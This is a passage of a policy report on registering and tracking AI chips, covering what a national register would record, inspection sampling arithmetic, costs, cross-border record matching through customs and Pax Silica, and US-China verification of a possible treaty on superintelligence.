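|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Check rules on training | Small numbers of chips bought by individuals |
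| CNAS, 2023 | Detect smuggling | Possibly purchases of 8 or fewer chips |
| CNAS, 2025 | Detect smuggling | Transfers of up to 100 items in three months |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Prevent superintelligence | Holdings of up to 16 H100 equivalents |

### Which chips should count?

The simplest choice is to reuse an export-control threshold, such as the TPP of 6,000 that several governments have adopted, because exporters already classify their chips this way. But Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 6,700, so a government that used this threshold alone would have to register gaming computers that contain the card.

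A register could exclude gaming cards by adding a test of data transfer speed, as Japan did in 2025, but this would also exclude the powerful H800. Exempting small holdings seems better. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is equivalent to about 38 of these gaming cards, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would have to report.

A fixed threshold will cover more and more ordinary chips over time. In 2023 CNAS expected the performance that a dollar buys to double roughly every two years. Officials therefore need the power to raise the threshold without a new law. They could also stop tracking old chips, as the OHGOOD proposal suggests. The proposal does not settle whether to include doubtful cases, since deleting an entry later is much easier than finding a chip that nobody recorded, but a register that covers fewer chips may win support more easily. *International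 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) supports a fairly low threshold for data-centre chips, on the grounds that running the register would cost little.

### What goes into an entry?

A government could register chips, servers or whole clusters. A list of clusters is short and useful for energy planning, but it wouldn't tell an official who found a server in a warehouse where the server came from. A list of servers would help customs officers, since exporters ship servers. But technicians swap GPUs between servers, and a smuggler can remove them. The best option is probably to register each chip and link it to its current server and site.

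*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives further reasons to track chips rather than look for data centres. Several data centres can train one model together, secret sites may be hard to find, and only a few companies make the chips.

| Field | Who has the information |
|---|---|
| Serial number and model of the chip | Manufacturer |
| Serial number of the server | Server maker |
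| Owner, and who ultimately controls the owner | Owner |
| Address, and who operates the site | Data-centre operator |
| Status: in use, stored, under repair, lost or scrapped | Owner |
| Large customers renting the chip | Cloud company |
| Date of the last change, with an invoice or other evidence | Buyer and seller |

CNAS's draft rule covers most of these fields but not customers or the parties that own the chip owner. It calls for the most tamper-resistant identifier an inspector can read on the device, which could be better evidence than a sticker.

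### Keeping the entries up to date

The manufacturer or importer would create the entry, and the owner would normally be responsible for it after that. In a shared data centre, the operator should confirm the chips' location, because the owner may be a tenant who rarely visits.

| Event | Who reports it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture or import | Maker or importer | Without it, the chip never enters the register |
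| Sale | Seller, with confirmation from the buyer | A seller could otherwise invent a buyer |
| Move | Owner, with confirmation from the new site | Inspectors would go to the wrong address |
| Repair | Owner and repair company | The replacement has a different serial number |
| Loss or theft | Owner | Many losses at one company may indicate smuggling |
| Scrapping | Owner and recycler | A smuggler could claim to have scrapped a chip |
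| Export | Exporter | Customs can compare the shipment with the register |

The proposals differ a lot on timing. CNAS would give owners until the end of the following month, so the owner of a server that moved on 1 January could wait until the end of February to report it, when the server could be almost anywhere. The OHGOOD proposal suggests seven days. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice before any transfer, as well as approval. Seven days seems reasonable for domestic sales, and advance notice makes more sense for exports, which officials may want to stop.

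Repairs would probably be the most common reason for a large data centre to update the register. An operator with 100,000 GPUs would report about 450 replacements a year at the Illinois rate, or 5,000 if CNAS's 2023 estimate of a 5% failure rate is right. It could automate these reports, since it already has to record each new GPU in its own inventory.

Of the events a register would record, scrapping is the easiest to fake. The draft treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. A national register could instead accept a certificate from an approved recycler and send inspectors to watch only a sample of the scrappings.

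### Counting the chips already installed

A rule that applied only to new chips would miss millions of existing ones. The first count would have to begin with owners declaring what they hold, and officials could then compare the total with the number they expected:

**Expected chips = made and kept in the country + imported − exported − scrapped**

Suppose a country that makes no AI chips has imported 100,000, exported 12,000 and scrapped 3,000. It should have 85,000 left. If owners declare 78,000, officials need to account for the other 7,000.

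Manufacturers' sales records are the best place to look for undeclared chips. The draft treaty would collect several years of records from chip designers, server makers and distributors. Officials would need to approach fairly few companies at first. Convergence Analysis, a research group, estimated that Nvidia and AMD accounted for more than 95% of sales of high-end AI chips, though in China officials would also need Huawei's records. Officials could follow the invoices from these companies to the buyers and ask any buyer that hadn't declared its chips what it had done with them. They may be unable to trace chips beyond a reseller that has closed.

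Customs data can help check the total and identify importers that the manufacturers didn't mention. The data can't be matched to individual chips unless the declarations include serial numbers. Electricity use is a check only on large sites. The draft treaty rates it as somewhat useful for a domestic count of clusters of 10,000 or more H100 equivalents, and doesn't rely on it for smaller ones. A steel plant or an ordinary data centre can use as much power as an AI cluster, so someone still has to visit the site.

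The timetable in the draft treaty starts with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips. Governments would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, those of more than 1,000 by day 10 and those of more than 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, which is hard to reconcile with Article V of the treaty, which requires a register of all covered clusters within 120 days. The schedule also depends on governments having prepared in advance and regarding superintelligence as an emergency, and a ministry with an ordinary budget would need longer.

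*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should locate existing stockpiles soon, because chips become much harder to track as they spread to many small owners.

An amnesty might persuade some owners of smuggled chips to come forward. The draft treaty also suggests paying people to bring in their chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair. But *International Security Applications* predicts that perfect coverage will be very difficult, partly because a government could press companies to falsify their records to hide its own data centres.

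### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

Suppose the register lists 8,000 chips at a data centre and 1% of them, or 80, are missing. Each time an inspector picks an entry at random, there is a 99% chance that the chip is there. The chance that 300 chips in a row are all there is only about 5%, so:

**Chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%**

The number of chips an inspector needs to check hardly depends on the size of the site. If 1% of the chips were missing, checking 300 would give nearly the same chance of finding a missing one at a site with 80,000 chips as at a smaller site. The inspector has to choose the sample from the register, because a sample of the machines in the racks would never include a missing chip.

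The arithmetic changes if inspectors check whole servers. The 8,000 chips at this site would fill 1,000 servers with eight chips each. To save time, an inspector might choose 38 servers and check all 304 chips in them.

| What is missing | 300 chips chosen at random | All chips in 38 random servers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 chips, one from each of 80 servers | 95% | 96% |
| 10 whole servers | 95% | 32% |

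Smugglers are more likely to take whole servers, as they allegedly did in the Taiwanese case. When a server is gone, all eight of its chips are gone, and checking the other seven tells the inspector nothing new. The inspector has really made 38 checks, not 304, and 1 − 0.99³⁸ is only about 32%. To get back to 95%, the inspector would need to visit about 260 servers, but could check just one chip in each. (The number is a little below 300 because the inspector never picks the same server twice.)

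If the inspector finds all 300 chips, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are missing, although a few servers could still be missing.

The same method works for a whole country. CNAS gives the number of checks as:

**ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)**

Here *S* is the number of registered chips, *N* is the number of missing chips that officials want to be able to detect, and *p* is the confidence they want. For 10,000 missing chips out of a million and 90% confidence, officials need 229 checks, or about 460 a year if they repeat the process every six months.

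Random checks would usually miss smaller schemes. The servers that allegedly reached China in the Taiwanese case contained about 590 GPUs. If that many were missing out of a million registered chips, 460 random checks would have only about a 24% chance of finding one missing. Customs officers would have a much better chance if they looked up every exported server in the register. Inspectors could also concentrate on new or little-known buyers, as CNAS suggests, and visit established cloud companies less often.

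Checking how developers use chips takes far more work than checking where the chips are. Shavit considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A developer could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month with about 1,300 of them. To have a 90% chance of catching this run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

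### Powers to ask, enter and punish

A national register would require a law that makes owners report their chips, because the owners officials most want to hear from won't report voluntarily. The law would have to cover domestic sales as well as imports and exports. A national government can impose this duty on companies in its own territory more easily than the United States can impose it on companies abroad. Convergence Analysis concluded that worldwide reporting to the United States would require a drastic expansion of the foreign direct product rule and would probably provoke objections from allies.

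Officials also need the right to enter data centres and warehouses, switch on the machines they choose, and see the contracts of both the site's operator and its tenants. They should be able to arrive at short notice. The version of the US Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that a company with enough warning can move the evidence. Avellar proposes that companies send inspectors an inventory and a map of the racks before a visit, which is useful as long as inspectors don't reveal which machines they will check until they arrive.

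The penalties should give companies a reason to find out where their chips went. CNAS argues that US export law discourages this, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations and a company that knows little about its customers runs less risk. A register law could fine owners for late or wrong entries whatever their intentions, and reserve prison for those who lie.

The OHGOOD proposal adds a deposit. A chip's developer might pay 5% of the chip's price, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back over five years if the register was correct. For a $40,000 chip, that is $2,000, or $400 a year. This might be enough to make an honest company keep its records in order, but it wouldn't stop a smuggler. Deposits on 590 such chips would total about $1.2 million, while prosecutors put the illegal profit in the Taiwanese case at about $21.2 million.

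Finally, the law would have to protect trade secrets. It could limit the purposes for which officials may search the register, and make it a crime to leak what they find.

### Is nuclear accounting a good model?

Governments have kept detailed accounts of nuclear material for decades. Under the IAEA's standard agreements, each country runs its own accounting system. Plant operators record what arrives and leaves, and regularly measure what they have. Any difference between the records and the measurement is *material unaccounted for*:

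**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

The government reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happened, nearly the same deadline as in CNAS's draft rule. IAEA inspectors then check the accounts against the nuclear material.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. A plant that handles uranium as a powder or liquid can't measure it perfectly, so its records may not balance even when nobody has stolen anything. If a chip is missing, the inspector knows its serial number and its last owner.

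In most other respects, chips are harder to track than nuclear material. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that manufacturers make millions of chips a year, and that chips are easy to carry and have many civilian uses. They also don't emit radiation that port detectors could pick up, and foreign customers can use them remotely. And as the IAEA learned in Iraq, accurate accounts of declared sites don't prove that there are no others.

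Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control has managed. One such preparation is to build an incomplete system early, with legal powers that let governments close the gaps quickly if they later decide to. A modest national register would fit that advice.

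### What would it cost?

CNAS estimated in 2023 that a US register with 500 inspections a year would cost about $10.9 million annually. Of this, $9.9 million would pay for staff, with three people in a central office and one in each of 30 offices around the world. Spare chips to lend to owners during inspections would cost $0.8 million. Each inspection would cost only $200, because owners would post their chips to the nearest office, so 5,000 inspections a year would raise the total to only about $11.8 million. A pilot might cost less than $1 million.

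A country that inspected only its own territory wouldn't need 30 offices abroad, but it might want inspectors to visit data centres, which costs more than having owners send in their chips by post. CNAS also leaves out what owners would spend on reporting, and the cost of following up missing chips could be large. If each of Shavit's 232 inspectors cost $300,000 a year, as CNAS assumes for its staff, together they would cost about $70 million a year.

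Even that is small beside the value of the hardware. At $40,000 each, $70 million would buy 1,750 GPUs.

### Objections

Small users such as universities and start-ups may have nobody to handle the registration paperwork, but exempting them creates a loophole. Under CNAS's 2025 draft, a seller could transfer 100 eight-GPU servers every three months, or 3,200 GPUs a year, without notifying anyone. The exemption should therefore depend on an owner's total holdings, including those of related companies. Under the OHGOOD proposal, the register would still record that a chip had gone to a small user, with an order number, and a large company that later bought the chip would have to register it again. *The Closing Window* would limit small users' direct purchases, so they would mostly rent computing power instead. That would make tracking easier, but universities would depend on a few cloud companies.

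A register needs to follow each chip for perhaps five to eight years. Chips improve so quickly that some entries will be out of date before the first count is finished, but older chips can stay in demand for years. The H200 belongs to a generation of chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and Chinese companies were still seeking permission from two governments to buy it in 2026.

A spy or a competitor would learn a great deal from a list of every AI chip in a country. The OHGOOD proposal would publish the register by default, and points out that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. But a chip register is more sensitive, because reactors are hard to hide anyway and a company's stock of chips can reveal its plans. Publishing only national totals would be safer. Officials could also store addresses separately from serial numbers, and let customs officers look up one server at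 a time without being able to download the list. These measures would limit the damage from a leak but couldn't rule one out.

**Remote access.** A list of owners and addresses would have correctly placed Datasection's chips in Osaka but omitted Tencent. CNAS's draft has the same weakness, because it doesn't count a lease as a change of ownership. Under the OHGOOD proposal, cloud companies would report rentals within seven days, using software that updates the register automatically. Reporting every customer who rents a GPU for an hour would be excessive, so a government could require reports only for rentals above a set amount of computing power. Customers could still hide behind an intermediary unless the intermediary had to report too.

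**Government overreach.** Convergence Analysis notes that a register would make it easier to introduce later restrictions, such as limits on a company's computing power, though it wouldn't restrict anyone by itself. Supporters see this as an advantage, but people who distrust the government that would hold the register will see it as the main reason to oppose one, and better data security won't change their minds.

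### The missing pieces

Serial numbers would be the easiest missing information to collect. Companies already have them but don't generally have to give them in licence applications, customs forms or subsidy reports. A duty to report domestic sales would be harder to introduce, and none of the five jurisdictions seems to have one for AI chips. Private owners also don't generally have to report broken or scrapped chips, so officials can't tell whether a chip has been scrapped or hidden.

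Only China appears to have asked data-centre operators across the country how many chips they have, but its codes for computing resources may not stay with a chip when it is moved. Taiwan could register chips at the factory, while the other jurisdictions would have to rely largely on importers and foreign manufacturers.

Most jurisdictions also have no staff to check chips against a list. Customs officers examine goods at the border, energy officials review electricity use, and licensing staff read applications. A register would need inspectors who can enter a data centre, ask to see a particular GPU and recognise a fake.

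## Could the jurisdictions join their records?

A national register can show that a chip has left the country, but the exporting government needs confirmation from the importing one to know that it has arrived. None of the five jurisdictions seems to have arranged such confirmation for AI chips, and their existing records would be hard to match even if they exchanged them.

### One server in three countries

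Suppose a Taiwanese company builds a server with eight B200s and sells it to an operator in Osaka. A year later, one GPU fails and a technician replaces it. The operator then sells the server to a data centre in Frankfurt.

| Event | Government record | Problem for matching |
|---|---|---|
| Server leaves Taiwan | Export declaration, perhaps a permit | Usually no serial numbers |
| Server arrives in Japan | Import declaration | May have a different product code from the Taiwanese one |
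| Technician replaces a GPU | Usually none | One of the eight serial numbers has changed |
| Server leaves Japan | METI licence, export declaration | Need not mention the purchase from Taiwan |
| Server arrives in Germany | Import declaration | Later sales within the EU normally leave no official record |

The METI licence is probably the most useful of these records, although an exporter with a bulk licence might not have to apply for a separate one for this sale. The US government would normally have no record of either sale. If the server disappeared on the way to Frankfurt, Japanese officials wouldn't know it hadn't arrived, and German officials wouldn't have been expecting it.

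### How two registers could match

The governments would first have to agree on what identifies a chip. The manufacturer's name and serial number would usually be enough, and officials could check the chip's cryptographic key if they suspected a false label. Identifying only the server would not work, because after the repair in Osaka it would reach Frankfurt with a GPU that Taiwan had never recorded in it. German officials would need the Japanese repair entry to find out why.

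The governments would also have to agree on which chips to report. The H800, for example, was on the EU's 2025 list but not on Japan's list of May 2025. If each register followed its own country's list, an H800 sent from Osaka to Germany would appear in the German register with no matching record in the Japanese one. To avoid this, the governments would only need a shared list for cross-border notices. Their export laws could still differ, and each could register more chips at home.

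Before the chips left, the exporter would file a notice with their serial numbers, the recipient and the expected arrival date. The recipient would report the delivery to the register in its own jurisdiction, which would forward the confirmation to the exporter's register. The EU already does something similar for alcohol, tobacco and fuel that move between member states before anyone has paid excise duty. The sender files an electronic document, the shipment gets a unique code, and the recipient has five working days after delivery to confirm it, so officials know whom to ask about a shipment that hasn't been confirmed.

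Some notices will fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a typing error or a delay at customs. Suppose Taiwan records 10,000 GPUs leaving for Japan in a month and Japan records 9,960 arriving. The other 40 might be waiting in a warehouse. But the difference would also be 40 if 240 GPUs were missing and Japan had wrongly recorded 200 from Singapore as coming from Taiwan. Comparing serial numbers would reveal both the missing GPUs and the misrecorded ones.

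The governments would need a deadline for explaining a mismatch, perhaps 30 days, and the right to request inspections from each other. They would also need a rule for disputes, such as when an exporter has a signed receipt but the buyer denies receiving anything. The safest rule may be to count a chip as missing until an inspector has seen it working or it has passed a location check.

If the third country has no register, the exporting government could ask for a *delivery verification certificate*, in which the importing country's authorities confirm that goods arrived. Export-control agencies have used these certificates since the Cold War. They show that a server arrived, but not what happened to it later.

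### Why customs data can't do the job

Every lawful border crossing already creates a customs declaration, so comparing declarations might be easier than building registers, but no six-digit product code covers only AI chips. Nearly all countries use the same six-digit codes, known as the Harmonized System, and add further digits of their own. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) used three codes that cover servers, graphics cards and related parts, but these also include goods unrelated to AI.

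Two countries can also put the same goods under different codes. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan reported roughly $13 billion of trade in the three codes combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, the code for processing units such as complete servers, while Taiwan reported larger amounts under the other two. The United States also has a specific code for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest. A plausible explanation is that most GPUs arrive inside servers or on graphics cards.

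Counting units doesn't solve the problem, because the number of units can change while the number of chips stays the same. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's ruling *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) concerns an Nvidia GB300 rack assembled in Mexico. Each rack contains 18 trays from Taiwan, each with four GPUs. The trays and the finished rack have the same six-digit code, so 18 units can enter Mexico and one unit can leave with the same 72 GPUs inside. The agency also ruled that the rack's country of origin for certain tariffs is still Taiwan, although it comes to the United States from Mexico.

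Governments can write more precise tariff codes. Since January 2026 the United States has had a special tariff line for products containing chips within certain ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, according to a notice from the US customs agency's Cargo Systems Messaging Service. The H200 falls within one of these ranges, which covers 14,000 to 17,500 TPP and 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU could add their own codes, using a shared definition.

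Changing the worldwide codes would take much longer. The next edition comes into force on 1 January 2028. The World Customs Organization's summary, *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, describes new codes for vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste but doesn't mention AI chips. The organisation normally reviews the codes every five years, so the next opportunity may not come until about 2033.

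### The Wassenaar Arrangement and Taiwan's status

It would be difficult to agree on common rules through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United States and every EU country except Cyprus, but not China or Taiwan. Russia is also a member and can block any change, and CSIS notes that members can usually add items only once a year. The founding document also says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which would make it hard to adopt a scheme openly aimed at diversion to China.

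Some Wassenaar members have coordinated controls informally without Russia, an approach that CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one". This may explain why Japan, South Korea and the EU chose the same TPP threshold of 6,000. But a shared control list only determines which exports need a licence, and doesn't require one government to tell another about a shipment.

Taiwan has no diplomatic relations with Japan, South Korea, the United States or any EU country, so it usually makes agreements with them through unofficial offices. It reached a customs-assistance agreement with Japan this way in 2017, and the two could probably do the same for exchanging chip records. An agreement that included both Taiwan and China would be much harder to reach, because Beijing objects to anything that treats Taiwan as a state.

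### What governments already share

Customs authorities can ask one another about particular shipments. The EU, for example, has customs-assistance agreements with Japan, South Korea and China. But such agreements work mostly on request, so an official usually has to suspect something before asking.

In 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and might have contained restricted Nvidia chips. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination. Singapore asked the American and Malaysian authorities for help. If the countries had joined their registers, Singapore's officials could have looked up whether the servers had arrived, although a false entry in Malaysia's register might still have misled them.

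The main political grouping is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including founding members Japan and South Korea. The European Commission signed for the EU in June, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). China has not joined. Taiwan is a "non-signatory participant", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026).

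Pax Silica's members have promised little on export controls. They agree in the *Pax Silica Declaration* that governments should help one another enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technologies, but the text mentions neither export controls nor shared records. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration non-binding and says it introduces no new semiconductor policies.

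A shipping project within Pax Silica comes closer to joined records. Malay Mail (2026) describes it as a kind of digital passport that would certify the origin and route of electronic components passing through the Panama Canal. The call for bids, the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), offers up to about $50 million for a platform that combines customs, port and shipping data. The platform would use AI to look for signs of false declarations, such as an X-ray image that doesn't match the declared goods. Approved shippers would get faster clearance, and a cryptographically signed log would record who had the goods at each stage.

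The U.S. Department of State's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for bidders says that other countries would follow only after a successful pilot in Panama. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea are on the list of priority economies, but the only EU countries on it are Finland, Greece and Sweden. So the platform might eventually cover the imagined server's journey to Osaka, but Germany would have to be added to the list before the platform could cover Frankfurt.

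A more basic limitation of the project is that the log described in the call ends at the destination port, although the call says the platform should connect the supply chain as far as "end-use deployment". In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly reached the buyer's storage sites before going on to China. A log that ended at the port would not have recorded any onward shipment from those sites.

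### Sharing records without sharing everything

The jurisdictions could link their records of AI chips without combining their registers, which even allies may refuse to do because the records are sensitive. Each could keep its own data, exchange notices with the others only for chips that cross a border, and answer questions about one serial number at a time.

Governments could also compare lists of serial numbers in scrambled form. Each government would run the numbers in its register through the same mathematical function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and officials would compare only the results. However, serial numbers tend to follow patterns, so someone could work them out by scrambling every possible number until one matched. Adding a secret key to the calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but anyone who held the key could still test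 guesses.

### Could the United States and China verify each other's chips?

Rivals have exchanged detailed records before. Under New START, a nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber a unique identifier. They notified each other of movements and exchanged full data every six months, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. But each side had only hundreds of deployed missiles and bombers, all under government control, while there are millions of AI chips, many owned by private companies.

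*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that declares and monitors AI chips. Inspectors would check both where the chips were and what they were doing. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors could compare the declarations with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If inspectors still couldn't rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let them confirm that the chips stayed off. In return, members could keep using their chips for permitted services, such as existing versions of ChatGPT.

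The United States would have to stop its companies' largest training runs and open their data centres to international inspection, even though it leads the world in AI infrastructure. China would have to declare Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips that reached it illegally. It would also have to accept more intrusive checks than the location tracking it objected to in 2025.

Supporters argue that such an agreement is necessary because superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it. Neither the United States nor China could remove the danger by stopping alone, and neither is likely to stop without evidence that the other has. Export controls don't solve this problem, because they may slow China but don't limit American developers.

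*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also considers rules narrower than a ban on the most advanced AI, such as a duty to evaluate the risks of powerful models before releasing them widely. It describes six ways to check compliance. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. Anyone cheating might have to defeat several at once, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

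The political obstacles are at least as large. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the United States as choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of chip controls, with a middle path more likely than either. None of these three approaches would require the United States to declare its own chips to China.

Even willing governments might doubt that they could catch cheating soon enough. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, quotes the American arms-control negotiator Paul Nitze, who thought verification should detect a significant violation in time for the other side to respond. That standard is hard to meet for chips. With 10,000 hidden H100s running at 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, a developer could perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 29 days. Governments that compared their records every three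 months might find the missing chips only after the training had finished. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that withstand an adversary with highly capable AI.

Critics also think a strict agreement would be undesirable even if it worked. It could delay medical and scientific advances, and an international body that can order data centres to switch off their chips would be very powerful. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Supporters would reply that these drawbacks are worth accepting if the alternative is a serious risk of human extinction, so the disagreement is largely about how likely extinction is.

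A smaller agreement would avoid some of these objections. The United States and China could declare only their largest clusters and let each other inspect a few, without limiting what anyone trains. Both would learn whether the checks work before relying on them. They would have to reveal where those clusters are, but clusters that large may already be hard to hide from satellites.
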